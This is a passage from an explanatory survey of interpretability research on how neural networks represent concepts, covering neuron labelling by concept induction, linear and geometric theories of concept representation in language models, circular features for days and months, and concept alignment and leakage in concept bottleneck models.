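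*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) later applied the method to a second set of photographs, using a different network trained on ten scenes from the SUN2012 collection. The study confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these passed the Mann-Whitney test. Six of the confirmed neurons are labelled "snowy mountain", which is one of the ten scenes. Another is labelled "broccoli, cheese", though none of the scenes is a kind of food. This neuron passed the test easily, but it may respond to something that food photographs share with kitchens or dining rooms.

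### Textures instead of objects

In a 2026 study of agricultural images, Dalal and colleagues cut patches of 20 by 20 pixels from the corners and centre of each image, and used neither object labels nor a search engine. Most patches show little or none of the plant, but networks can often classify them anyway. On WeedCrop, a dataset of crops and weeds, accuracy on patches averaged 91%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers wanted to know what the neurons respond to in these patches.

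Each class in the ontology is a range of values for one image measurement, for example 0.105 to 0.150 for a particular Gabor filter, which responds to texture with a certain direction and spacing. Because the measurements come directly from the pixels, the new test images need no labels. The measurements are complete, so the program could safely treat any fact missing from the ontology as false.

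The study covered five datasets: cassava diseases, sugarcane diseases, flowers, WeedCrop, and weeds photographed from the air (OpenSprayer). For each dataset and patch position, the researchers used four network architectures and chose 50 neurons at each of three depths. They favoured neurons whose activations varied a lot and correlated with the network's confidence. DL-Learner then had 60 seconds to find an expression for each neuron from one family of measurements, using 70% of the patches. The researchers tested the expressions on the other 30%.

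To pass, a pair of a neuron and a family of measurements needed a p-value below 0.05 on the Mann-Whitney test and a large enough difference, which they measured with Cliff's delta:

δ = (pairs in which the first group is higher − pairs in which it is lower) / (all pairs)

In the crosswalk example above, δ is (10 − 2)/12, or 0.67. δ is 1 if every value in the first group is higher and 0 if neither group tends to be higher. Dalal and colleagues required a δ of at least 0.33. If there are no ties, a δ of 0.33 means that in about two thirds of pairs, the patch that satisfies the expression activates the neuron more than the patch that does not.

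The researchers attempted 105,000 combinations. DL-Learner returned an expression for 77,027 of them, and 48,013 were suitable for testing. Both requirements were met by 13,164, which is 27.4% of those tested and 12.5% of those attempted. For one family, which measures shape, the search never found an expression more specific than Thing in 7,759 runs.

The requirement for a large difference removed many pairs. In total, 22,332 pairs had a p-value below 0.05. For cassava, the largest of the five datasets, only 2,164 of the 6,046 pairs below this limit also had a large enough δ. For WeedCrop, the smallest, 1,641 of 1,642 did. This is expected, since only large differences are statistically significant in a small dataset.

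Middle layers had the highest pass rates. The table gives the percentage of tested pairs that passed for several families, and the mean over all combinations of dataset and patch position.

| Measurements | Middle layers | Later layers | Deepest layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 64.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gabor filters | 60.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tamura texture (coarseness, contrast, direction) | 55.2% | 46.6% | 33.6% |
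| Chebyshev–Fourier (spatial frequencies) | 54.4% | 33.8% | 18.0% |
| Objects (number, area, position) | Not tested | Not tested | 8.5% |
| Mean for all families tested | 40.2% | 26.9% | 12.0% |

The means exaggerate the effect of depth because the researchers did not test every family in every layer. They asked the language model Claude Sonnet which combinations were worth testing, and so tested the two most successful families only in middle layers. But the Tamura and Chebyshev–Fourier rates also fall with depth, so the choice of families can't explain the whole decline.

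Neurons in deep layers may still detect things people would recognise, despite the low rate. The earlier studies found object labels for many neurons just before the output, and this ontology has no classes for leaves or weeds. Its concepts are also harder to understand. "A Gabor value between 0.105 and 0.150" is exact, but somebody has to look at the patches to tell whether "finely striped" is a fair description.

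### Mapping activations to classes, and formulas without axioms

Concept induction labels one neuron at a time, but a layer may represent a concept through a combination of neurons. Another method starts from a class in the ontology and trains a classifier to recognise it from the activations. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used such classifiers to explain a network's outputs in the ontology's terms. For example, if one classifier detects an equine and another detects a striped coat, the zebra axiom implies that the photograph shows a zebra. If the network also outputs "zebra", this derivation is a possible explanation.

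In the 2024 study, only 6% of fire hydrant photographs activated the neuron that concept induction had labelled "fire hydrant". But when Dalal and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of all 64 neurons in the layer, it recognised new photographs of fire hydrants with 92.5% accuracy. The layer therefore contained information about fire hydrants even though that neuron's label was wrong, so a classifier's accuracy can't confirm the label of a single neuron.

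Such a classifier needs labelled examples for every class, whereas concept induction can search two million classes using only the object labels on the photographs. A classifier can also detect information that the network does not use, so the network may not have reached the answer "zebra" by the steps in the derivation.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extends Network Dissection to logical combinations of labels, according to Dalal and colleagues. Suppose a neuron marks 100 pixels, of which 50 belong to zebras and 40 to tigers, and the images contain 60 pixels of each animal. The overlap score, intersection over union (IoU), is 50/110 = 0.45 for "zebra" and 40/120 = 0.33 for "tiger", but 90/130 = 0.69 for "zebra or tiger".

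This formula uses only the labels, with no axioms relating them. The program can't derive that zebras and tigers both have stripes, so the formula gives no reason to expect the neuron to activate for a striped cat. But the labels in a formula also don't need to have anything in common. Mu and Andreas found some neurons with abstract meanings and others that responded to several unrelated concepts. A search for a single class would describe the second kind badly.

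### Several valid labels for one neuron

A neuron can have several labels that all pass the same tests. In the scene classifier, four labels for neuron 3 were confirmed and also passed the Mann-Whitney test. Two were ECII's first and second choices, and the others came from CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4.

| Label for neuron 3 | Source | Photographs of the label that activate it | Other photographs that activate it |
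|---|---|---|---|
| Night table | Concept induction, first choice | 90% | 57% |
| Pillow | Concept induction, second choice | 98% | 61% |
| Dresser | CLIP-Dissect | 95% | 66% |
| Bedroom | GPT-4 | 98% | 63% |

Neuron 3 may respond to bedrooms, which would explain the other three labels because night tables, pillows and dressers usually appear there. Or it may respond to a combination of furniture and fabric that none of the four labels describes. The percentages don't show which is true, partly because each method used a different set of other photographs. The tests also compare a label with photographs of mostly unrelated things, when the useful comparison is with the most plausible alternative labels. Here, that would require photographs of bedrooms without night tables, and of night tables in a shop.

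ECII's own ranking does not solve this problem. For neuron 50, it ranked "night table" (coverage 0.972) above "pillow" (0.966). On new photographs, "night table" scored 66% and failed, while "pillow" scored 99% and passed. Of ECII's second choices for the 50 neurons, 14 were confirmed, and all 14 passed the Mann-Whitney test.

A validated label shows only that the neuron's activation and the concept tend to occur together, even if no rival label fits as well. The later layers might give that neuron almost no weight. Testing Freiesleben's second condition for representing a concept requires altering the neuron and checking whether the prediction changes as expected. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their associations do not show which features cause a classification, and they propose such interventions as future work.

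Their results suggest that the distinction matters. The flower networks classified only 1.7% of patches correctly, barely above the 1% expected from guessing, yet 28% of the tested pairs passed. The cassava networks classified 34% correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing, but only 19% of pairs passed. The flower networks' neurons tracked many textures in the patches, even though the patches hardly helped those networks identify the flowers.

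## Is a concept a direction or a region in a model's internal space?

Methods that label neurons one at a time can only find concepts that lie along a single axis of a layer's activation space. Geometric definitions use the whole space. Some identify a concept with a direction along which the concept becomes more likely or more intense. Others identify it with a region that contains the activations of the inputs to which the concept applies.

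### Convex regions

The idea that concepts are regions of a space is older than its use on neural networks. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed it in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) as a theory of how people think. The dimensions of a conceptual space are ways in which things can seem similar, such as hue, saturation and brightness for colours. Each thing is a point, and the distance between two points represents how different the things seem. A concept like "apple" combines regions for properties such as colour, shape and taste.

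Gärdenfors's central thesis is that natural properties correspond to convex regions. A region is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. On this view, if two shades are red, every shade between them must be red too.

He argues that convexity helps people learn concepts from few examples. Suppose ten shades run from orange to purple, and a child has heard people call the third and seventh "red" and say that the first and ninth aren't. The other six shades are unlabeled, so 2⁶ = 64 extensions of "red" fit what the child has heard. If "red" has to be convex, only four fit, because the fourth, fifth and sixth shades must be red, the tenth can't be, and only the second and eighth are open.

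Convexity also follows from a simple form of the prototype view, in which people store one typical example, or prototype, of each category and assign each new thing to the category with the nearest prototype. The border between two categories is then the flat surface halfway between their prototypes, and regions enclosed by such borders are always convex.

Neither argument for convexity is conclusive. Any strong restriction on the possible extensions would help a learner, so the advantage in learning isn't a reason to choose convexity in particular. The argument from prototypes works only if every prototype counts equally. Suppose two prototypes are at 0 and 3 on a line, and distances to the first are halved because its category is more varied. The second category then gets only the points between 2 and 6, while the first gets everything below 2 and above 6, which is not convex. "Not red"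 isn't convex either, since there are other colours on both sides of red.

Convexity also depends on the choice of dimensions. Psychologists can estimate the dimensions of a conceptual space from people's judgements of similarity, but training determines a network's dimensions. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's example, tigers and zebras are at opposite corners of a square, and lions and cows are at the other two. The midpoint between the tiger and the zebra is also the midpoint between the lion and the cow, so "striped" and "not striped" can't both be convex there.

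### Directions that change one thing at a time

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave it a precise form for models that predict the next word of a text. Such a model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and has a fixed vector γ(y) for each word y. The probability that y comes next is

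P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

In this account, a concept is anything about the output that can change while the rest stays the same, such as its language or the sex of the person it mentions. Two concepts are causally separable if any value of one can occur with any value of the other. Sex and the choice between English and French are causally separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". The choice between English and French is not causally separable from the choice between English and Russian, because a word cannot be switched to both French and Russian at once.

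A vector v represents a concept W if adding it to the vector of any context makes W more likely and leaves every causally separable concept Z as it was:

P(W = 1 | λ + αv) > P(W = 1 | λ)

P(Z | λ + αv) = P(Z | λ)

for every α above 0. If v represents "female", adding it should favour "queen" over "king" without favouring "roi" over "king".

Park and colleagues find such directions by averaging the vector differences between paired words that differ only in the concept, such as γ("queen") − γ("king"). They prove that if all the differences for a concept point the same way, their common direction also works as a linear classifier for it. A concept activation vector comes from a trained classifier, which can pick up accidental correlations. If the French texts in the training examples were mostly about men, a classifier for French would partly detect men. The difference between an English word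 and its French translation doesn't have this problem.

They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. The concepts included verb tenses, plurals, capital letters and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the word pairs lined up with the concept's direction much better than random pairs did, even when the pair being tested wasn't used to compute the direction. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction from French to Spanish also separated French from Spanish passages of Wikipedia, while the direction for sex did not.

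In another test, they gave the model the phrase "Long live the" and added increasing amounts of the vector for "female". The most likely next word changed from "king" to "queen", and by the end "king" had dropped out of the top five. But the capitalised "Queen" ranked above "queen" at the start and below it at the end. Their relative probability should not have changed under the second condition, because capitalisation and sex are causally separable. The definition therefore fits this model only approximately.

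### Why ordinary angles are not enough

Park and colleagues show that, if concepts are directions, training doesn't determine the angles between them, so these angles may not measure how related the concepts are. Training depends only on the model's probabilities, which are computed from the products λ · γ of context vectors λ and word vectors γ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ by Aγ and every λ by (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves these products unchanged but can change the angles.

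Suppose that the vectors have two dimensions and A sends (1, 0) to itself and (0, 1) to (1, 1).

| | Original model | Transformed model |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from male to female | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction from English to French | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Vector of some context | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Product of the context with male to female | 2 | 2 |
| Product of the context with English to French | 3 | 3 |
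| Angle between the two directions | 90° | 45° |

Both models make the same predictions, but the concepts look unrelated in one and related in the other.

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines which vectors count as perpendicular. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it makes all causally separable concepts perpendicular. To estimate one, they assume that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary gives little information about one concept when you know its value for another. A French word, for example, is about as likely to refer to a man as an English one. This leads to the formula

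⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) records how the coordinates of the word vectors vary together across the vocabulary. If the original model's covariance is the identity matrix, the formula gives 0 for the two directions in both columns of the table, so they are perpendicular in both models.

Under a causal inner product, the vector that detects a concept is the same as the vector that changes it. In LLaMA-2, most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions were mostly related concepts, such as the ten involving verbs. The formula for the inner product is partly a convention, because many inner products satisfy the same requirements and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing among them. The formula also applies only to the vectors at the model's output.

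A similar problem exists in inner layers. Doubling a ReLU neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged but can also change the angles between vectors. Parallel vectors stay parallel, so a cosine similarity of 1 between two vectors for "rock" would stay 1 after any such rescaling. Intermediate values, such as the average of 0.08 that Ramaswamy and colleagues found, depend partly on the coordinates.

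*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes more generally that there is a family of linear representation hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Anyone who treats the two columns of the table as the same representation can still claim that concepts are directions, but can't claim anything about ordinary angles. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

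### Categories and hierarchies

Word pairs can define the concept "male or female", but no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) therefore extended the definition to features such as "is an animal". They also required that making "animal" more likely not change the relative probability of its subcategories, such as "mammal" and "bird".

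If the vector for "animal" meets this condition exactly, every animal word must have the same inner product with it, because otherwise adding the vector would favour some animals over others. "Cat" is then exactly as much an animal as "dog", so the vector can't represent the difference between typical and atypical members that psychologists find in human categories. Park and colleagues expect the products in trained models to vary somewhat around this shared value.

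The common value also gives the vector a definite length, so vectors for different features can be added and subtracted. Suppose that, after the transformation that makes the causal inner product the ordinary one, "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" is (2, 1, 0) and "bird" is (2, 0, 1). The step from "animal" to "mammal" is (0, 1, 0), and the step from "mammal" to "bird" is (0, −1, 1). Both steps are perpendicular to "animal". Park and colleagues prove that this holds for any category and its subcategories if exact vectors exist. A choice among several categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile or fish, is represented by a polytope, a solid shape whose corners are the vectors for those categories.

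One study estimated vectors for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet in Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Each noun category's vector was computed from some of its words and tested on the others. On a scale where 1 means full membership, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. This pattern disappeared when the word vectors were randomly reassigned among words. A larger model, LLaMA-3-8B, gave similar results.

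The shuffling shows that the vectors depend on meaning, but the shapes could still have another source. The LessWrong forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular steps and polytopes turn up almost everywhere, including places where they should not. Any four points that don't lie in one plane, for example, are the corners of a tetrahedron, whatever they stand for. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), earlier theory also predicts such shapes from training alone, because training a classifier tends to move its categories towards the corners of a regular polytope in the final layer.

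The hierarchy has stronger support, though its explanation may be different. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives it from how often words appear near each other in text. For parts of the WordNet hierarchy, the directions in which the word vectors vary most separate broad categories first and then narrower ones, both in a simple word model trained on co-occurrence and in large language models. The paper concludes that the hierarchical geometry is robust but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions.

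### Concepts as slices, and when data reveal them

These definitions depend on the words a language model can produce. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, offer one that also applies to images and other data. They assume that each observation X comes from a vector of hidden variables Z through an unknown function, X = f(Z), and that different values of Z give different observations. A concept is a matrix A, and an observation has the concept with value b if

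AZ = b

Suppose a picture's hidden variables are the redness, size and brightness of the object it shows. The concept of redness is the row (1, 0, 0), and all pictures with redness 0.9 lie on one plane. Adding the row (0, 1, 0) gives a concept with two values, redness and size, and the pictures that share both lie on a line. Such planes and lines, which need not pass through the origin, are called affine subspaces. They are convex, but they are thinner than Gärdenfors's regions because each one fixes the concept at one exact value. To allow for noise, Rajendran and colleagues work with examples that lie near the subspace rather than on it.

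Rajendran and colleagues prove that data can reveal the concepts even though nobody observes Z, provided there is one general dataset and several others, each filtered for particular values of one or more concepts. For any two basic concepts, some dataset must be filtered for the first and not the second. This condition would fail if every dataset filtered for red objects were also filtered for small size, much as the test with red vertical lines could not separate colour from orientation.

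Under these conditions, the data determine each basic concept except for its scale and zero point. True redness values of 0, 0.5 and 1 might come out as 3, 5 and 7, or as 7, 5 and 3. Recovering n basic concepts typically takes n + 2 datasets, however many hidden variables there are. Five concepts among 1,000 hidden variables would typically take seven datasets, while methods that reconstruct all the hidden variables would need about a thousand.

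On artificial data with two to four concepts, the recovered values explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the true ones. Rajendran and colleagues also applied their framework to truthfulness in LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They steered it with a vector that depended on the question, which raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7% to 29.5%. An existing method with a fixed vector reached 28.8% and disturbed the model's other predictions less. They assumed that truthfulness has a linear representation, so the experiment does not test the definition. The theorem does not test it either, because it gives conditions for recovering concepts that are affine subspaces but does not establish whether "striped" is one.

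### From directions to a concept lattice

A cut-off turns a direction into a region. Redness of exactly 0.9 is a plane, but redness of at least 0.9 is everything on one side of that plane, called a half-space. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, uses half-spaces to connect the linear representation hypothesis to formal concept analysis. Each attribute m has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an object with vector v has the attribute if

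v · d ≥ τ

A concept is the intersection of the half-spaces of its attributes, so it is always convex.

Suppose "flies" has the direction (1, 0) and the threshold 2, while "lays eggs" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold 3. Three animals have the following vectors.

| Animal | Vector | v · d for "flies" | v · d for "lays eggs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | (3, 4) | 3 (yes) | 5 (yes) |
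| Bat | (4, 0) | 4 (yes) | 2.4 (no) |
| Salmon | (1, 4) | 1 (no) | 3.8 (yes) |

Replacing each "yes" with a cross gives a formal context with four formal concepts. The most general contains all three animals and has no attributes. The two below it are the fliers (sparrow and bat) and the egg-layers (sparrow and salmon). The most specific contains only the sparrow, which has both attributes. The geometry, unlike an ordinary formal context, also classifies animals that have no row. A penguin at (1, 5) would be an egg-layer that doesn't fly.

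Real attributes rarely have such sharp borders, so Xiong replaces the yes or no with a probability:

P(m applies to v) = σ(α(v · d − τ))

Here σ again returns a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how quickly the probability rises near the threshold. With α = 1, the sparrow flies with probability 0.73 and the bat with probability 0.88. If we put a cross wherever the probability is at least 0.5, the table does not change. If we raise that minimum to 0.8, we remove the sparrow's cross for "flies" and the salmon's cross for "lays eggs", which has a probability of 0.69.

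Xiong proves that the resulting concepts always form a lattice. This is limited evidence about language models, because every table of crosses produces a lattice, even one built from random directions and random thresholds. Xiong acknowledges in the proof that the result is standard formal concept analysis once the table is fixed. Researchers need to test whether a model's directions reproduce a table that people would recognise.

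Xiong used five parts of WordNet, on animals, plants, food, events and cognition. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, chose a set for each domain and decided which entries had each attribute. Xiong then computed a vector for each entry from a model's last layer, found the direction that best separated entries with an attribute from those without it, and set the threshold for having the attribute halfway between the two groups' averages.

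Another experiment tested whether the geometry could predict WordNet's hierarchy. Each concept has a profile of how strongly its vector points along each attribute's direction. One concept counts as a kind of another if it scores highly on the other's prominent attributes. The table gives F1 scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B. F1 combines precision and recall and reaches 100 for perfect predictions. The centroid baseline uses only averages of vectors.

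| Domain | Attributes, random baseline | Attributes, centroid baseline | Attributes, Xiong's directions | Hierarchy, centroid baseline | Hierarchy, Xiong's directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 45.3 | 63.7 | 82.5 | 66.7 | 77.1 |
| Plants | 47.3 | 63.3 | 82.4 | 63.8 | 70.4 |
| Food | 46.4 | 68.1 | 80.1 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
| Events | 48.6 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| Cognition | 50.1 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 56.8 | 69.6 |

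Gemma-7B did about as well. Mistral-7B was close behind on attributes but weaker on the hierarchy. For plants, its score of 57.1 was below the centroid baseline's 60.5. Among LLaMA-3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones did somewhat better on the physical domains and much better on events and cognition.

The attribute scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, which may share errors with the models under test because they learned from similar text. The hierarchy scores are better evidence because people built WordNet, although the directions behind them still come from GPT-4o's table. A score of about 80 leaves many wrong crosses, and a single wrong cross can remove a formal concept. The hierarchy test uses the graded profiles instead of the crosses, which avoids this problem but also means the test doesn't show that the models contain the exact lattice.

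Xiong's examples of combining concepts are harder to accept. Nothing is both a horse and a zebra, so their closest common specialisation should be empty, but the top results were "horse", "pony", "stallion", "mare" and "foal". The results for their closest common generalisation correctly included "ungulate", but also included "stallion". The formula may partly explain these errors. For a specialisation, it takes the smaller of the two concepts' values on each attribute, but a specialisation has to meet the requirements of both concepts, so the formula should take the larger.

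### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts have an order that no single direction can represent. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle with a radius of 1, starting with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so the two days have the same value along the direction of the first coordinate. Other directions may give all seven days different values, but none puts Sunday next to Monday and also keeps the rest in order.

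*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found such circles in real models. It defines a feature as a function that assigns a vector to each input in some set. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or parts that are never active together, like indicators for different dog breeds. Otherwise, it is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other.

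Researchers searched for irreducible features by training or reusing sparse autoencoders and grouping dictionary units with similar directions. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the group for days of the week ranked 9th on their measure of irreducibility, the one for years of the twentieth century ranked 15th, and the one for months ranked 28th. All three formed circles in calendar order.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles that represent days and months, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of the 144 about months. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. In both models, they replaced the position on the circle with that of another day or month and set the rest of the layer's activation to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole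 layer's activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 questions about days and 10 about months correctly, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

This evidence counts against the claim that every concept is a single direction, but less against the claim that concepts are half-spaces. In the example above, the product with Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday alone. Only the concept "day of the week", whose values are the seven days, needs both dimensions, and the definition of Rajendran and colleagues allows for this because their matrix can have two rows. Engels and colleagues accept that the circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of the space.

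Engels and colleagues found few other irreducible features that they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether more exist. Researchers have since reported curved structures for numbers, places and times. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites several of these reports, including one by Bhalla and colleagues (2026) that treats the curved surfaces themselves as the features to recover. If concepts are curves, the points between two known values should also mean something, such as Monday night between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral, where the phrase "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday.

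Gupta and colleagues tested this reading in Llama-3.1-8B and found evidence against it. They varied the clock time in sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}" and measured how far this moved the activation around the circle. The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and the phrase "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the activation around the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted for an event, but moving it in a direction outside the circle's plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

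The researchers also moved an early layer's activation around the circle in equal steps. The model's later activations and predictions changed little near each day's position and quickly between days. This pattern came partly from the day names among the possible next words, but a weaker version remained after the researchers excluded those words. The stable zones also extended inwards and outwards from the circle, like seven spokes of a wheel. Activations from tens of thousands of web page excerpts, each ending in the name of a day, formed seven clusters with almost nothing between them.

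On this evidence, each day has its own direction from the centre of the circle. If we assign every activation in the plane to the nearest of the seven days, the regions are convex wedges, as Gärdenfors's argument from prototypes predicts. But Gupta and colleagues could not identify any concept that an activation halfway between Monday and Tuesday belongs to, even though a smooth curve through the seven days passes through that activation.

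## When does a model's concept mean the same as a person's?

A direction or region that separates red things from everything else may not match what a person means by "red". Suppose the unit for "red" in a concept bottleneck model returns 0.95 for red apples, 0.75 for red balls and 0.1 for anything that isn't red. With a cut-off of 0.5, the unit labels every picture correctly. But the part of the model that computes the output receives the number, not the label, so it can separate apples from balls with a cut-off of 0.85. The explanation for the output "apple" would then be "because it is red", even though the balls are just as red.

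Concept alignment is agreement between how a model and a person use a concept. In this example, the model and the person agree on every label but use "red" differently. Researchers call the cause leakage, meaning that a concept's value carries information that does not belong to the concept but helps the model predict its output. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates leakage with a model that sorts photographs of celebrities into men and women. The model's value for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which raises the score for "male".

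### How leakage shows up

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes an experiment with white figures on a black background. Researchers used complete labels to train a network to predict the shape and size of figures in the centre of the picture. They then froze the network, moved the figures towards two opposite corners, and trained a classifier to tell which corner was closer, using only the predicted shape and size. A figure's shape and size contain no information about its position, yet the classifier did better than random guessing. The network had learned to keep shape and size separate from position only for figures in the centre.

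Researchers disagree about what causes leakage. Havasi and colleagues attribute it to representing yes-or-no concepts with continuous numbers, as in the apple example. They consider a model that must distinguish cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail", which both animals have. If the values for "fur" vary continuously, the model can use small differences to encode the species.

Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would prevent this, but not all leakage. Marconato and colleagues mention a unit for "red" that also activates for a few blue objects. If most of those are balls, the unit's mistakes carry information about shape even after rounding. They conclude that leakage occurs because the unit depends on something other than its concept.

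Debole and colleagues measure leakage by comparing predicted concepts with true labels. They order the concepts from the least to the most correlated with the output. They then train one classifier on the true labels of the first concept, another on its predicted values, and repeat this with the first two concepts, the first three and so on. A classifier that has only the least relevant concepts should do badly. If it does better with predicted values than with true labels, the predicted values must contain extra information. Here is an invented example with three concepts, where an F1 score of 1 is perfect:

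| Concepts available | F1 with true labels | F1 with predicted values | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least relevant one | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Two least relevant | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The measure counts negative gaps as 0 and divides the average gap by the largest value it could have:

LEAK = (average gap) / (1 − average F1 with true labels) = 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 0.43

This measure can overstate leakage when the true labels are coarse. A value that rises smoothly as people get younger contains more information than a yes-or-no label for "young", and the measure would count the extra information as leakage even though all of it is about age.

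### A definition based on interventions

Marconato and colleagues define alignment using a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each computed by a rule from its direct causes and random noise. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its causes.

In this account, properties of the world cause an input such as a picture. The machine turns the picture into variables M₁, M₂ and so on, and a person turns the same picture into human concepts H₁, H₂ and so on. Averaging over the pictures that could go with given values of the human concepts gives a map from the person's concepts to the machine's variables.

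They explain the definition with a game of transferring names. Imagine that a person has a knob for each of their concepts and a display of the machine's values. They turn the knob for redness and watch the display. If one value responds only to this knob, and in a way they can follow, they can call that value "redness". For this to work, each machine concept must have the form

M_j = μ_j(H_π(j), N_j)

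where π(j) is the human concept that goes with machine concept j, μ_j is a function and N_j is independent noise. Marconato and colleagues set two conditions:

- **No mixing.** While the matching human concept stays fixed, changing the other human concepts does not affect M_j.
- **Monotonicity.** As the matching human concept increases, M_j always rises or always falls, on average over the noise.

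Every human concept also needs at least one machine concept. It may have several, as when a machine stores a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Suppose a person's concepts are redness, r, and size, s, both between 0 and 1. The table gives the values of four possible machine concepts for four pictures.

| r | s | 2r + 1 | s² | r + 0.5s | (s − 0.5)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
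| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.64 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

A machine with the concepts 2r + 1 and s² is aligned with this person. Each value depends on one knob and rises with it, although neither equals the person's own value.

If r + 0.5s replaces 2r + 1 as the unit for "red", the machine is no longer aligned. A cut-off of 0.75 still labels all four pictures correctly, but changing the size changes the value, which violates the no-mixing condition. The value (s − 0.5)² depends only on size but violates monotonicity. It is the same for the small and the large objects, so a person could not use it to tell them apart.

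### Calculating leakage in the example

Marconato and colleagues define leakage as the advantage that concept values give in predicting a label that should not depend on them:

Λ = (best average log-likelihood with the concept values) − (best average log-likelihood without them)

The log-likelihood of a prediction is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Suppose the label is "large", the four pictures are equally common, and the predictor's only input is the unit for "red". Without that input, the predictor can do no better than give each answer a probability of ½, so its average log-likelihood is log₂ ½ = −1. If the unit computes r + 0.5s, its value is different for each picture, so a flexible predictor can learn which values belong to large objects and always give the correct answer a probability of 1, for an average of 0. The leakage is the difference between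 the two averages, 1 bit. If the unit computes 2r + 1, the leakage is 0, because the value is the same for small and large objects of the same redness.

Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned concepts have no leakage in this sense, but a concept can have no leakage without being aligned. For example, (s − 0.5)² contains no information about redness, but it isn't aligned with size. A result of zero leakage also holds only for the label tested. A unit for "red" that partly encodes the background would show no leakage for "large" if background and size were unrelated, but it might show leakage for another label.

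### Concepts that affect each other

The knobs in this example are independent, but many human concepts are not. If someone heats a piece of metal, its colour changes too. A person who knows this would expect a machine's values for temperature and colour to change together when the metal gets hotter.

Marconato and colleagues show that a machine can meet this expectation and still mislead its user. Suppose its values for temperature and colour both match the person's whenever it receives a picture of the metal. If the person then raises the temperature value inside the machine to white-hot, but the machine has no link between the two values, the colour value stays grey. This matters for concept bottleneck models because one of their main attractions is that people can correct concepts by hand. To rule out this mismatch, Marconato and colleagues also require that changing a human concept and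 changing the matching machine concept have corresponding effects.

Marconato and colleagues also relax the no-mixing condition for concepts that belong together. A machine may rotate an object's horizontal and vertical position into two other coordinates, because a person can work out how the two pairs are related. Mixing the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky would be much harder to follow. A person must be able to simulate and reverse the map within each group of concepts. They acknowledge that whether a person can do this depends on their knowledge and mental abilities, so there is no single correct way to define the requirement precisely.

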